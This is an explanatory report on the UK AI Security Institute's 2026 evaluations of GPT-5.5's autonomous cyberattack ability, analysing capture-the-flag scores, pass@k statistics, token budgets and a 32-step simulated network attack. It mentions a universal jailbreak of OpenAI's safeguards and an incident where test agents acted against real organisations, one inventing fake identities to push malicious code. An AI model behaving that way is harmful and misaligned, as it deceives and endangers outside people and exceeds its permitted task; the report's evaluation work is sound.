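# The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests of GPT-5.5's cyberattack capability

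## What did the UK AI Security Institute test, and what did it report?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to break into computer systems. In spring 2026 it tested GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and published the results on 30 April, a week after the model's release. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. The first was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose results AISI had published earlier in April.

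### A government body that tests AI models

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in November 2023. Three months later it had about two dozen researchers. AISI now says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year, and access to leading models before their release. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ.

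The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that a government should test AI models because companies' tests of their own models followed no common standard, took place mostly inside the companies, and produced results that outsiders could not verify. A state evaluator is also free of commercial pressure. The government added that only governments can run tests on national security questions, because such tests require very sensitive information.

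AISI could report on GPT-5.5 but had no authority to block its release, because the institute's founding paper gave it no power over the companies. It is not a regulator, does not certify models as safe, and takes no responsibility for release decisions. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published by AISI, describes the institute's role as "a secondary check". Its access to unreleased models depends on cooperation, which the leading companies agreed to at the Bletchley summit.

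The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* narrowed its focus to risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and fraud. Its remit no longer included bias or freedom of speech.

### From chat questions to simulated networks

AISI's early cyber work, in 2023, looked at how much a chatbot could help an inexperienced attacker. Specialists at the security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into separate tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or copying data out of a network, and scored language models on each task against expert performance. AISI concluded that the models available at the time might help a novice with a limited number of these tasks. The finding was tentative because the scores were expert judgements and nobody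 had measured how novices did without a model.

Tests of this kind show more about what a model knows and how well it can advise than about what it can do by itself. To test what it can do by itself, testers run the model as an *AI agent*, a system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Software called a *scaffold* connects the model to its tools. In an early example that the research group METR supplied for the Bletchley summit, an agent had a single instruction, to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered for the exercise. The agent planned a phishing attack, and in one run it researched the student accurately and drafted a persuasive email, but failed to finish setting up an email account to send it from.

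By May 2024 AISI was testing agents on *capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks*. A CTF task is a self-contained security exercise in which the solver must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. In a simple task, the agent must send the right queries to a server to reach the file containing the flag. Each task's flag is fixed, so a program can mark the answer. AISI tested five publicly available models, which it did not name, on 83 tasks written for high-school students and 12 written for university students. The best models solved more than half of the high-school tasks. On the university tasks, they sometimes reverse engineered a file (worked out what a program does by taking it apart) but made no other progress.

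AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered two years of tests on more than 30 systems. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. Two years later, the best models completed 50%. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. The narrow cyber suite AISI used for GPT-5.5 has 95 CTF tasks at four difficulty levels, the highest of which is Expert.

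All such results depend on the *token budget*. Language models process text in fragments of words called tokens, and the token budget is the most tokens a model may process in one attempt. AISI allowed 300,000 tokens in its May 2024 tests of agents on short software tasks, and 100 million on its simulated networks in 2026. An agent with a large budget can abandon an approach that isn't working and try another, where an agent with a small budget would have run out of tokens and failed.

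Even a hard CTF task tests a skill in isolation, but a real intruder has to link dozens of actions across many machines, which may take days or weeks. AISI therefore built *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which an attacker must complete a chain of steps to reach a goal. For instance, an agent might find a password on one machine and discover that it also works on another. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes results from an early range with nine flags to collect in sequence, and shows how models did on the first three. Models were getting better at collecting the easiest of the three, but rarely collected the other two.

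AISI ran its 2026 tests on two newer ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. AISI first reported on these ranges in early 2026, after testing seven language models on them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete either range.

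### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model for everyday professional work, including writing code, researching online, analysing information, and making documents and spreadsheets. But OpenAI rates its cyber capability as High, the level below Critical in the company's risk framework. A Critical model could, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them. OpenAI's testers saw no sign that GPT-5.5 had reached that level. The company released the model to the public with *safeguards*, meaning refusal training, monitoring and account checks meant to stop it from helping attackers. Security professionals who pass OpenAI's vetting can apply for a version with fewer restrictions.

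Anthropic, by contrast, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports that around 40 organisations had access, including the 12 members of Project Glasswing, a partnership for sharing security information. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) adds that Anthropic paired the announcement with an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Anthropic held the model back to give defenders a head start. According to Axios, it expected another company to release a model with similar cyber capabilities in six to 18 months. AISI published its report on GPT-5.5 23 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, which explains much of the attention the report received.

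Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are no longer their makers' newest models. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and by September AISI was publishing tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later in the year, AISI still counted the April results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing.

### April and May 2026

In April, before publishing its findings on GPT-5.5, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model was the first to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

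OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April with a system card, a document describing the model's test results and safeguards. The card briefly summarised AISI's testing and listed one completion of The Last Ones in ten attempts. AISI published its own report on 30 April, which listed two completions in ten attempts. Much of the press coverage came in May.

AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* on Wednesday 13 May, a date inferred from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The post reported that the length of cyber task that AI can complete had been doubling every few months, and that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. This makes three published figures for GPT-5.5 on the same range, so anyone comparing press reports needs to check which publication each figure comes from.

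The May post also contained new results for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had given AISI a newer *checkpoint*, a version of a model saved at one stage of its training. Two checkpoints with the same product name can differ a good deal in ability. The newer Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the earlier one, and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new model release.

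### The main findings on GPT-5.5

According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI reported on 30 April that GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of expert-level tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview, and completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. It did not complete Cooling Tower, which no model had completed by then. AISI took the results as a sign that recent gains in cyber capability extend beyond one family of models, and said further gains could follow quickly if the capability is a by-product of general progress in reasoning, coding and autonomy. It also cautioned that its ranges lack some of the defences of real networks, such as staff who respond to an intrusion. In a separate test of OpenAI's safeguards, AISI's experts found a *universal jailbreak*, a way around them that worked for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.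 OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

### Which version of GPT-5.5 AISI tested

OpenAI gave AISI two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 before release. One was representative of the launch model, and the other refused fewer cyber requests. Testers want the second kind because a model that refuses to attack a test network scores zero on it, however skilled it is. OpenAI's summary of AISI's work does not state which checkpoint produced which score. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested GPT-5.5 on similar terms. OpenAI does say that the center's experts tested the model's cyber skills on launch versions and switched to the reduced-refusal checkpoint whenever they met a refusal.

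Ordinary customers can only use the public model, which OpenAI trains to refuse requests that would clearly enable an attack. OpenAI also runs automated monitors that block high-risk answers even when the model would give them, and it may restrict or ban accounts that show signs of misuse. AISI's capability scores therefore describe what GPT-5.5 can do for a tester with privileged access, not what a member of the public could get it to do. Digital Watch notes that AISI made this caveat itself.

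AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026 after a test of later models went wrong, explains in more detail why the institute tests under permissive conditions. It switches off some of the developers' safety filters and gives models access to the open internet to find the most they can do. The report stresses that the public does not get models in this form. In late July, in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber exercise, agents used that internet access to act against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented fake identities to win approval for it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It has since decided that evaluators must justify internet access case by case, and it is introducing monitoring that can block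 an agent's actions during a test.

Although AISI had permissive access to GPT-5.5, the reported scores probably understate the model's ability because AISI limited the length of each attempt. The model could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the narrow tasks and 100 million on the ranges, and its performance was still improving as it approached those limits.

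## How does the 95-task suite work, and how did GPT-5.5 score?

AISI's narrow cyber suite uses standalone hacking tasks to measure how difficult a task a model can complete by itself. GPT-5.5 completed almost all the tasks below the top level, Expert, so its published score of 71.4% covers only the Expert tasks. There are probably only 21 of these, so the score is much less precise than its decimal place makes it look.

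### Four levels of difficulty

AISI sorts the tasks by how much experience a human would need. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the lowest level, technical non-expert, suits someone like a data analyst, with a technical background but little security knowledge. Apprentice tasks need roughly one to three years of cybersecurity experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. These definitions have shifted a little, since the *Frontier AI Trends Report* put apprentices at under a year. By July, the suite had 96 tasks.

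The tasks cover web exploitation, cryptography, reverse engineering, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI built the advanced tasks with two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. In some advanced tasks, the model must exploit a memory flaw, a bug that lets an outsider read or overwrite memory that a program should protect. In others, it must attack cryptography or unpack malware whose author has scrambled the code to make it hard to analyse.

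Players in public CTF competitions often post their solutions online, where AI companies collect training data, so a model could score well on a public task from memory rather than skill. Irregular's design principles for its own challenge set include avoiding this kind of contamination. AISI keeps its tasks private, whereas OpenAI's CTF tests use publicly available challenges.

### Marking and token budgets

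An attempt passes only if the model submits the correct flag. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests on a 71-task version of the suite. Each model made five independent attempts at every task. It learned whether it had completed the task, but got no hints about partial progress and no credit for it. A model that found the weakness but ran out of tokens before submitting the flag therefore scored the same on that attempt as one that found nothing.

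AISI allows 50 million tokens per attempt on practitioner and Expert tasks. In its April tests of Mythos Preview, it allowed only 2.5 million on the two easier levels. An experiment that AISI ran with Irregular on models released up to November 2025 supports the larger budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates why this matters for risk assessment with the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. An attempt cost around $10 on average and always less than $60.

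McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on the CTF tasks, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Like GPT-5.5, all ten were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

### GPT-5.5's scores

By the time AISI tested GPT-5.5, the easier tasks no longer separated the leading models. According to The Decoder, every frontier model had solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 99% at practitioner level. OpenAI reports 100% on "lower-difficulty" tasks, but that figure may exclude the practitioner level or come from earlier runs. Either way, only the Expert tasks were still likely to show GPT-5.5's limits.

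On those tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 52.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to AISI's 30 April results. The Decoder and Digital Watch both report these figures. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is within the margin of error.

A week earlier, OpenAI had published different figures from AISI's testing in the GPT-5.5 system card. In those figures, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% ± 15.9 on pass@1, the second-highest result AISI had recorded, and 90.5% ± 12.9 on pass@5, the highest. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on pass@1 and 71.4% on pass@5. The April report also includes a score of 71.4%, but that is GPT-5.5's pass@1.

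### Pass@1 and pass@5

Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@5 is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in five attempts.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of four tasks. It solves task A every time, task B twice, task C once and task D never. It succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts, so its pass@1 is 40%. It solves three of the four tasks at least once, so its pass@5 is 75%.

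The gap between the two measures also gives some idea of where a model fails. In the system card, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two-thirds of its attempts at Expert tasks. If every task were equally hard for it and each attempt were independent, it would fail five times in a row with probability (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%, giving a pass@5 of 99.6%. Its actual pass@5 was 90.5%, because the failures were concentrated in a few tasks that it solved rarely or never.

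Whether pass@1 or pass@5 matters more depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker taking apart a copy of a program on their own computer can retry unnoticed as often as their budget allows, so pass@5 is the better guide. On a live system, a failed attempt may crash the target or alert its owner, so pass@1 is more relevant.

### How many Expert tasks are there?

The published percentages and error bars suggest that the Expert level had 21 tasks, though AISI has not confirmed this number.

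The inference starts with pass@5, which counts tasks, so each score must equal a whole number of tasks divided by the total. GPT-5.5's 90.5% fits 19 out of 21, and GPT-5.4's 71.4% fits 15 out of 21. A total of 42 would give the same percentages (38 and 30 tasks), but it would not give the same error bars. For a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1)), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. With 19 tasks out of 21, the calculation is:

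1.96 × √(0.905 × 0.095 / 20) = 0.129, or 12.9 percentage points

This exactly matches the error bar in the system card. The same formula gives 19.8 points for GPT-5.4, which also matches. With 42 tasks, GPT-5.5's error bar would shrink to 9.0 points.

Five attempts at each of 21 tasks makes 105 attempts, and every published pass@1 score corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 105:

| Model | Publication | Pass@1 on Expert tasks | Implied successes in 105 attempts |
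|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, 30 April | 71.4% | 75 |
| Mythos Preview | AISI, 30 April | 68.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, 23 April | 66.7% | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | Both | 52.4% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI, 30 April | 48.6% | 51 |

Only about one in ten percentages with a single decimal place would match a whole number of successes in 105 attempts by chance, and all five percentages do. The full suite could easily contain 21 Expert tasks. AISI reported results on only eight in July, but those belonged to a 70-task subset it uses for comparisons with older models.

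On this reading, GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview comes down to three successful attempts.

### Two kinds of error bar

GPT-5.4's score of 52.4% has an error bar of ± 19.2 in the system card and ± 9.8 in AISI's report of 30 April. The April report appears to use standard errors and the system card 95% intervals, because 19.2 divided by 9.8 is 1.96, the number that converts a standard error into a 95% interval. AISI also used standard errors in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The two error bars describe the same uncertainty, so comparing the publications requires converting one into the other first.

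The 95% intervals for the models' true success rates are wide, running from about 51% to 83% for GPT-5.5, based on its score in the system card, and from 33% to 72% for GPT-5.4. Whether GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 isn't clear from these intervals alone. A task-by-task comparison would detect a difference more reliably, because both models attempted the same tasks and probably found many of the same ones hard.

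AISI would need more Expert tasks to get a more precise score, because more attempts at the same tasks would not narrow the intervals much. If all 105 attempts counted as separate pieces of evidence, GPT-5.5's interval would be about ± 9 points. The published interval is ± 15.9 points, which suggests that AISI counted each of the 21 tasks as one piece of evidence. That is sensible, since five attempts at one task tend to turn out alike.

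### Why GPT-5.5 has two pass@1 scores

GPT-5.5's pass@1 rose from 66.7% in the system card to 71.4% in AISI's report, or five more successes. GPT-5.4's score stayed at 52.4%, so the tasks probably didn't change. The most likely explanation is that AISI ran GPT-5.5 again, perhaps using the other of the two checkpoints OpenAI had supplied. Chance could explain a change of this size.

Mythos Preview's score on Expert tasks fell instead, from 73% in AISI's first report in April to 68.6% on 30 April. A different selection of tasks or a further set of runs might explain the drop. These changes of four or five points, within weeks and under the same product names, are larger than the 2.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

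### More tasks solved, or the same tasks solved more often?

A model's pass@1 can rise because the model solves new tasks or because it fails less often on tasks it could already solve. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately, counting a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. On the CTF tasks, newer models had more tasks within reach and solved those tasks more reliably, with the largest gains on the harder tasks. They also used fewer tokens to solve the tasks within their reach.

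The system card's figures allow a rougher version of this comparison for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, again assuming 21 Expert tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 19 tasks at least once and succeeded in 70 of its 95 attempts at them, or 74%. It failed all five attempts at each of the other two. GPT-5.4 solved 15 tasks at least once and succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts, or 73%. The two models were about equally reliable on the tasks they could solve, and GPT-5.5 could solve four more. GPT-5.5 may still have been more reliable than GPT-5.4 on the tasks that GPT-5.4 could solve, because the four extra tasks were probably among the hardest and would have lowered GPT-5.5's average.

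### A 12-hour task in ten minutes

One reverse-engineering task drew particular attention. The solver had to decode a binary, a file of instructions for the machine, that was written in the programming language Rust. For ordinary programs, analysts have ready-made disassemblers, which turn those instructions into something a person can read, but for this task the solver had to build one. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds without human help, at a cost of $1.73, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). AISI put the time for a human expert at about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long.

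The $1.73 covers only a successful attempt, and an attacker would also have to pay for the failures. Irregular therefore proposes measuring *cost per success*, which AISI defines as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a model attempted a task five times, with two successes costing $1.73 each and three failures costing $10 each, the cost per success would be nearly $17, still far less than the cost of 12 hours of an expert's time.

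The result was also consistent with GPT-5.5's performance on the suite's other long tasks. In May, AISI reported that the longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours, so this task was probably the longest or close to it. Six tasks had estimated times of over eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed that limit.

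GPT-5.5's failures on Expert tasks must therefore have come mostly from tasks that take a human less than eight hours, unless the model had improved between the April and May tests. The time a task takes a human is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is for GPT-5.5. Some long tasks may be mostly methodical work, which a model can do very quickly, while a shorter task may depend on an insight that the model doesn't find. The times are also approximate, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others.

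### What isolated tasks cannot show

Someone solving a CTF task knows that there is a weakness, that it can be exploited, and roughly where to look. Real software may have no exploitable weakness, and an attacker can spend weeks finding that out. OpenAI lists several skills that are hard to measure with CTF-style tests, such as choosing which part of a program to attack, dismissing crashes that lead nowhere, and turning a bug into something an attacker can use. A model could score 100% on the Expert tasks and still be poor at choosing which part of a program to attack first.

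Isolated tasks also don't test whether a model can avoid detection. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, lists weak representation of defensive monitoring among the limitations of traditional CTF tests, along with lack of realism and limited complexity. In a CTF task, a model earns the same flag whether or not its method would set off a company's security alarms.

The Expert score also can't be used to predict how a model will do when it has to link many actions together. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. If it had only one try at each step and a 71.4% chance of success, as on the Expert tasks, its chance of finishing would have been about 1 in 50,000. Many of the steps are presumably easier than an Expert task, and a model that fails at one can go back and try something else. But a long attack also requires the model to keep track of what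 it has found, sometimes over tens of millions of tokens.

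## How does the company network simulation work, and how did GPT-5.5 complete it?

GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in one, two or three of ten attempts, depending on the publication. It did so with a simple agent and a very large token budget. On Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, GPT-5.5 got stuck before it reached the industrial control system.

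### The simulated network

The network has about 20 hosts (computers and servers) in four subnets, according to The Decoder's report on AISI's 30 April post. Companies divide their networks into subnets, or sections, partly so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no credentials, such as usernames, passwords or access keys. Its goal is to steal data from a protected internal database.

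In all of AISI's ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network. A real intruder first has to gain that access, for instance by tricking an employee or attacking an internet-facing server. The Last Ones doesn't test whether GPT-5.5 could do that.

In the chain McFadyen and colleagues describe, the agent does reconnaissance, mapping the network to learn which machines are on it and what software they run. It exploits weaknesses to gain control of programs or machines, steals credentials, and moves from one machine to another, which is called *lateral movement*. It also has to do some reverse engineering and establish further access.

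According to OpenAI, AISI builds its ranges around weaknesses that are common in working systems, including unpatched software, poor configuration and reused credentials. AISI also made sure there was a way through The Last Ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that in December AISI contrasted it with Zero Energy, a harder range with "no deliberately planted route to compromise". A skilled enough agent that keeps looking on The Last Ones will eventually find something useful, which is not guaranteed for an intruder on a real network.

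AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes an AISI chart on which the first milestone is initial reconnaissance and the ninth is full network takeover. An attempt counts as a completion only if it gets through all 32 steps. AISI also records how far each attempt got, which let it compare earlier models even though most of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, never finished.

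AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, an average of less than 40 minutes per step. GPT-5.5 had already solved standalone tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, so probably few of the individual steps were too hard for it. Completing all of them in one attempt was harder.

### Why 32 steps are harder than one

A single failure can end an attack that depends on a chain of steps. If an agent gets through each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes all 32 with probability *p*³². Small differences in *p* then have large effects:

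| Chance of getting through each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Completing the range in two of ten attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 95% at each step. GPT-5.5 would need a 99.7% success rate at each step to complete it in nine of ten attempts.

This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, but GPT-5.5's average progress suggests otherwise. With a 95% chance of completing each step, an agent would average between 15 and 16 steps per attempt. GPT-5.5 averaged around 22 on AISI's chart of 30 April, as The Decoder describes it. If two of the ten attempts reached step 32, the other eight must have averaged between 19 and 20 steps, compared with about 11 if every step were equally hard. GPT-5.5 was therefore probably quite reliable early in the chain and failed mostly later, either because the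 later steps are harder or because it was running out of tokens.

The arithmetic also doesn't account for finding the chain. As OpenAI notes, the agent has to discover the sequence of weaknesses as well as exploit them. Unlike in a CTF task, it must decide which of about 20 machines to focus on and recognise when something it found on one machine is useful on another. If it overlooks a password early on, it may later use millions of tokens trying to get into a machine that the password would have opened.

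AISI found that many earlier models quickly stopped making progress on this kind of sustained work because they struggled to keep track of their situation, recover from failures and plan far ahead. Giving them a larger budget mostly raised the cost of the test. That began to change with models released around November 2025.

### How the agent works

AISI's agent for the range uses ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), a standard design in which the model writes out its reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and repeats. The model works from Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with security-testing tools, and AISI adds some other tools. No human helps during an attempt. AISI calls its agent design simple and expects that a more elaborate one would get better results from the same models.

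The loop soon produces more text than fits in the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once. In the main experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, the smallest context window was 200,000 tokens, one five-hundredth of the 100 million tokens that AISI allows per attempt on the range. The agent therefore replaces the older part of its record with a summary that the model writes, a technique called *context compaction*. In those experiments, the agent did this whenever the text in use exceeded 130,000 tokens. AISI also used compaction on the range.

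Compaction lets an attempt continue until the budget runs out, but a summary may omit something that matters later, because the model has to choose what to keep before it knows how the attack will develop. A long attack also differs in this way from a series of separate CTF tasks, each of which the model starts with a clean record.

A budget of 100 million tokens can run out quickly, because budgets of this kind count what the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent normally rereads its current record before every action. With a record of 100,000 tokens, an agent would use up the budget in about 1,000 actions, or roughly 30 for each step of The Last Ones.

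Those 30 actions allow for failed tries. Suppose each try at a step succeeds half the time. An agent with only one try per step would almost never complete all 32 steps. With three tries, it would complete the range about 1% of the time, with five 36%, and with ten 97%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a real agent doesn't divide its tries evenly. But the example shows how a model that often fails at individual actions can still complete a long attack, and why the budget matters so much.

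### How success grows with the token budget

No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens, as it did for some older models, it would have recorded no completions.

The 30 million figure fits a general pattern. For each of 78 CTF tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found the smallest number of tokens any agent had used to solve it. This number grew with the time people take to do the task, in proportion to that time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. Tasks that take people an hour needed millions of tokens, so a 20-hour task like The Last Ones would need 8 to 20 times as many, or tens of millions. AISI cautions that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

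To see whether a budget is large enough to show what a model can do, McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast its score was still rising when the tokens ran out. They compared the score at the full budget with the score at half the budget:

*g* = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) converts the gain from doubling the budget into the gain from a tenfold increase at the same rate. If a model's score rose from 60% to 63% over the last doubling, *g* would be about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues treated any *g* below 1 point as a plateau.

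None of the ten models had reached a plateau on the CTF tasks. Once models had begun to solve tasks, the newer ones gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. The rank correlation between a model's release date and this gain was 0.94, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. Testing with a small token budget therefore underestimates newer models more than older ones.

On The Last Ones, a model's score was the average share of the 32 steps it completed. Three of the five models, GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had plateaued, and McFadyen and colleagues think they did so for opposite reasons. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seems to have reached the limit of its ability. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, though short of the maximum.

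The threshold is strict because each model made only five attempts at the range. One extra step in one attempt would raise the average score by 0.6 points and *g* by about 2, so a plateau means that none of the five attempts got any further between 50 million and 100 million tokens. For Mythos Preview, presumably some attempts had finished by 50 million tokens and the rest had stopped making progress.

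McFadyen and colleagues did not include GPT-5.5, but it was also still improving at the limits AISI set. In May, AISI said that results on its ranges would probably improve with more than 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint plateaued, which is a reason for some caution about that forecast, but GPT-5.5 completed the range less often than that checkpoint and so had more room to improve.

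A higher average score wouldn't necessarily mean more completions, either. An attempt that stopped at step 19 with 100 million tokens might reach step 25 with 200 million, which would raise the average but still be a failure. The published figures for GPT-5.5 don't show how many of its eight or so failed attempts were close to the end when the tokens ran out, so readers can't work out from them how often it would succeed with twice as many tokens.

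Later models have achieved more with fewer resources. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Its median run used 73 million tokens, cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours.

### Three counts for the same model

OpenAI's system card of 23 April reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the simulation once in ten attempts. AISI's report a week later put the count at two, and its mid-May post put it at three.

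AISI has explained a similar change for Mythos Preview, which improved because Anthropic supplied a newer checkpoint. AISI's May post doesn't explain the change for GPT-5.5 or mention the earlier counts, and OpenAI's system card and The Decoder's reports don't explain it either. The two most likely causes are a different version of the model and chance.

AISI had two pre-release checkpoints, one of which was representative of the launch model. If some of the early attempts used that checkpoint, refusals may have ended attacks that GPT-5.5 had the skill to complete.

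AISI may also have tested a third version. The Decoder describes the GPT-5.5 curve in the May chart as labelled "GPT-5.5-Cyber", the name of a variant that OpenAI began offering on 7 May to defenders of critical infrastructure for work such as authorised attacks on their own systems. OpenAI states in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it trained the variant mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. AISI's own text refers only to GPT-5.5, as does Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), so the label is weak evidence that AISI tested the variant. If it did, the third count may reflect fewer refusals rather than greater skill.

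Chance could account for the whole difference between one, two and three completions in ten attempts. If GPT-5.5's true success rate were 20% throughout, a set of ten attempts would produce one completion or none 38% of the time, and three or more 32% of the time.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. With two completions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. If the three counts came from separate sets of attempts on equally capable versions, they could be combined into 6 completions in 30 attempts, which is still a 20% rate but narrows the interval to between 8% and 39%. Some attempts may appear in more than one count, though, in which case the combined interval should be wider.

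The counts show that GPT-5.5 can complete the range, since one completion is enough to establish that. They also suggest it is fairly unlikely to succeed in most attempts with AISI's agent and budget. They don't support the claim that GPT-5.5 improved between April and May.

### What two in ten means for repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 20% success rate, five attempts give 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The other two published counts give quite different results:

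| Completions in ten attempts | At least one success in five attempts | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (OpenAI, 23 April) | 41% | 65% |
| 2 (AISI, 30 April) | 67% | 89% |
| 3 (AISI, mid-May) | 83% | 97% |

These figures are uncertain because the success rate is uncertain. The chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 12% if the true rate were at the low end of the interval for two successes in ten, and 98% if it were at the high end.

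An attacker with a 20% success rate would need five attempts per completion on average, which would use up to 500 million tokens at the full budget. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost cap of about $80 for AISI's earlier tests on the range. If an attempt with GPT-5.5 cost that much, a completion would cost about $400 on average, much less than 20 hours of an expert's time. The true figure could be considerably higher or lower, because the $80 comes from tests of older models with different prices.

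An attacker could also divide the same tokens into shorter or longer attempts. Splitting 100 million tokens into ten attempts would be a poor choice, because each would have only 10 million and no model has completed the range with fewer than 30 million. Using 500 million tokens in one attempt might work better than making five separate attempts, or the agent might stay stuck at the same step for longer. McFadyen and colleagues compared short and long attempts on software, mathematics and medical tasks, but not on the range.

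For the test itself, it is reasonable to assume that the attempts are independent if AISI resets the network and the agent between them, as testers usually do. Each attempt then starts fresh on the same problem, which GPT-5.5 has solved before, so more attempts should eventually produce another success.

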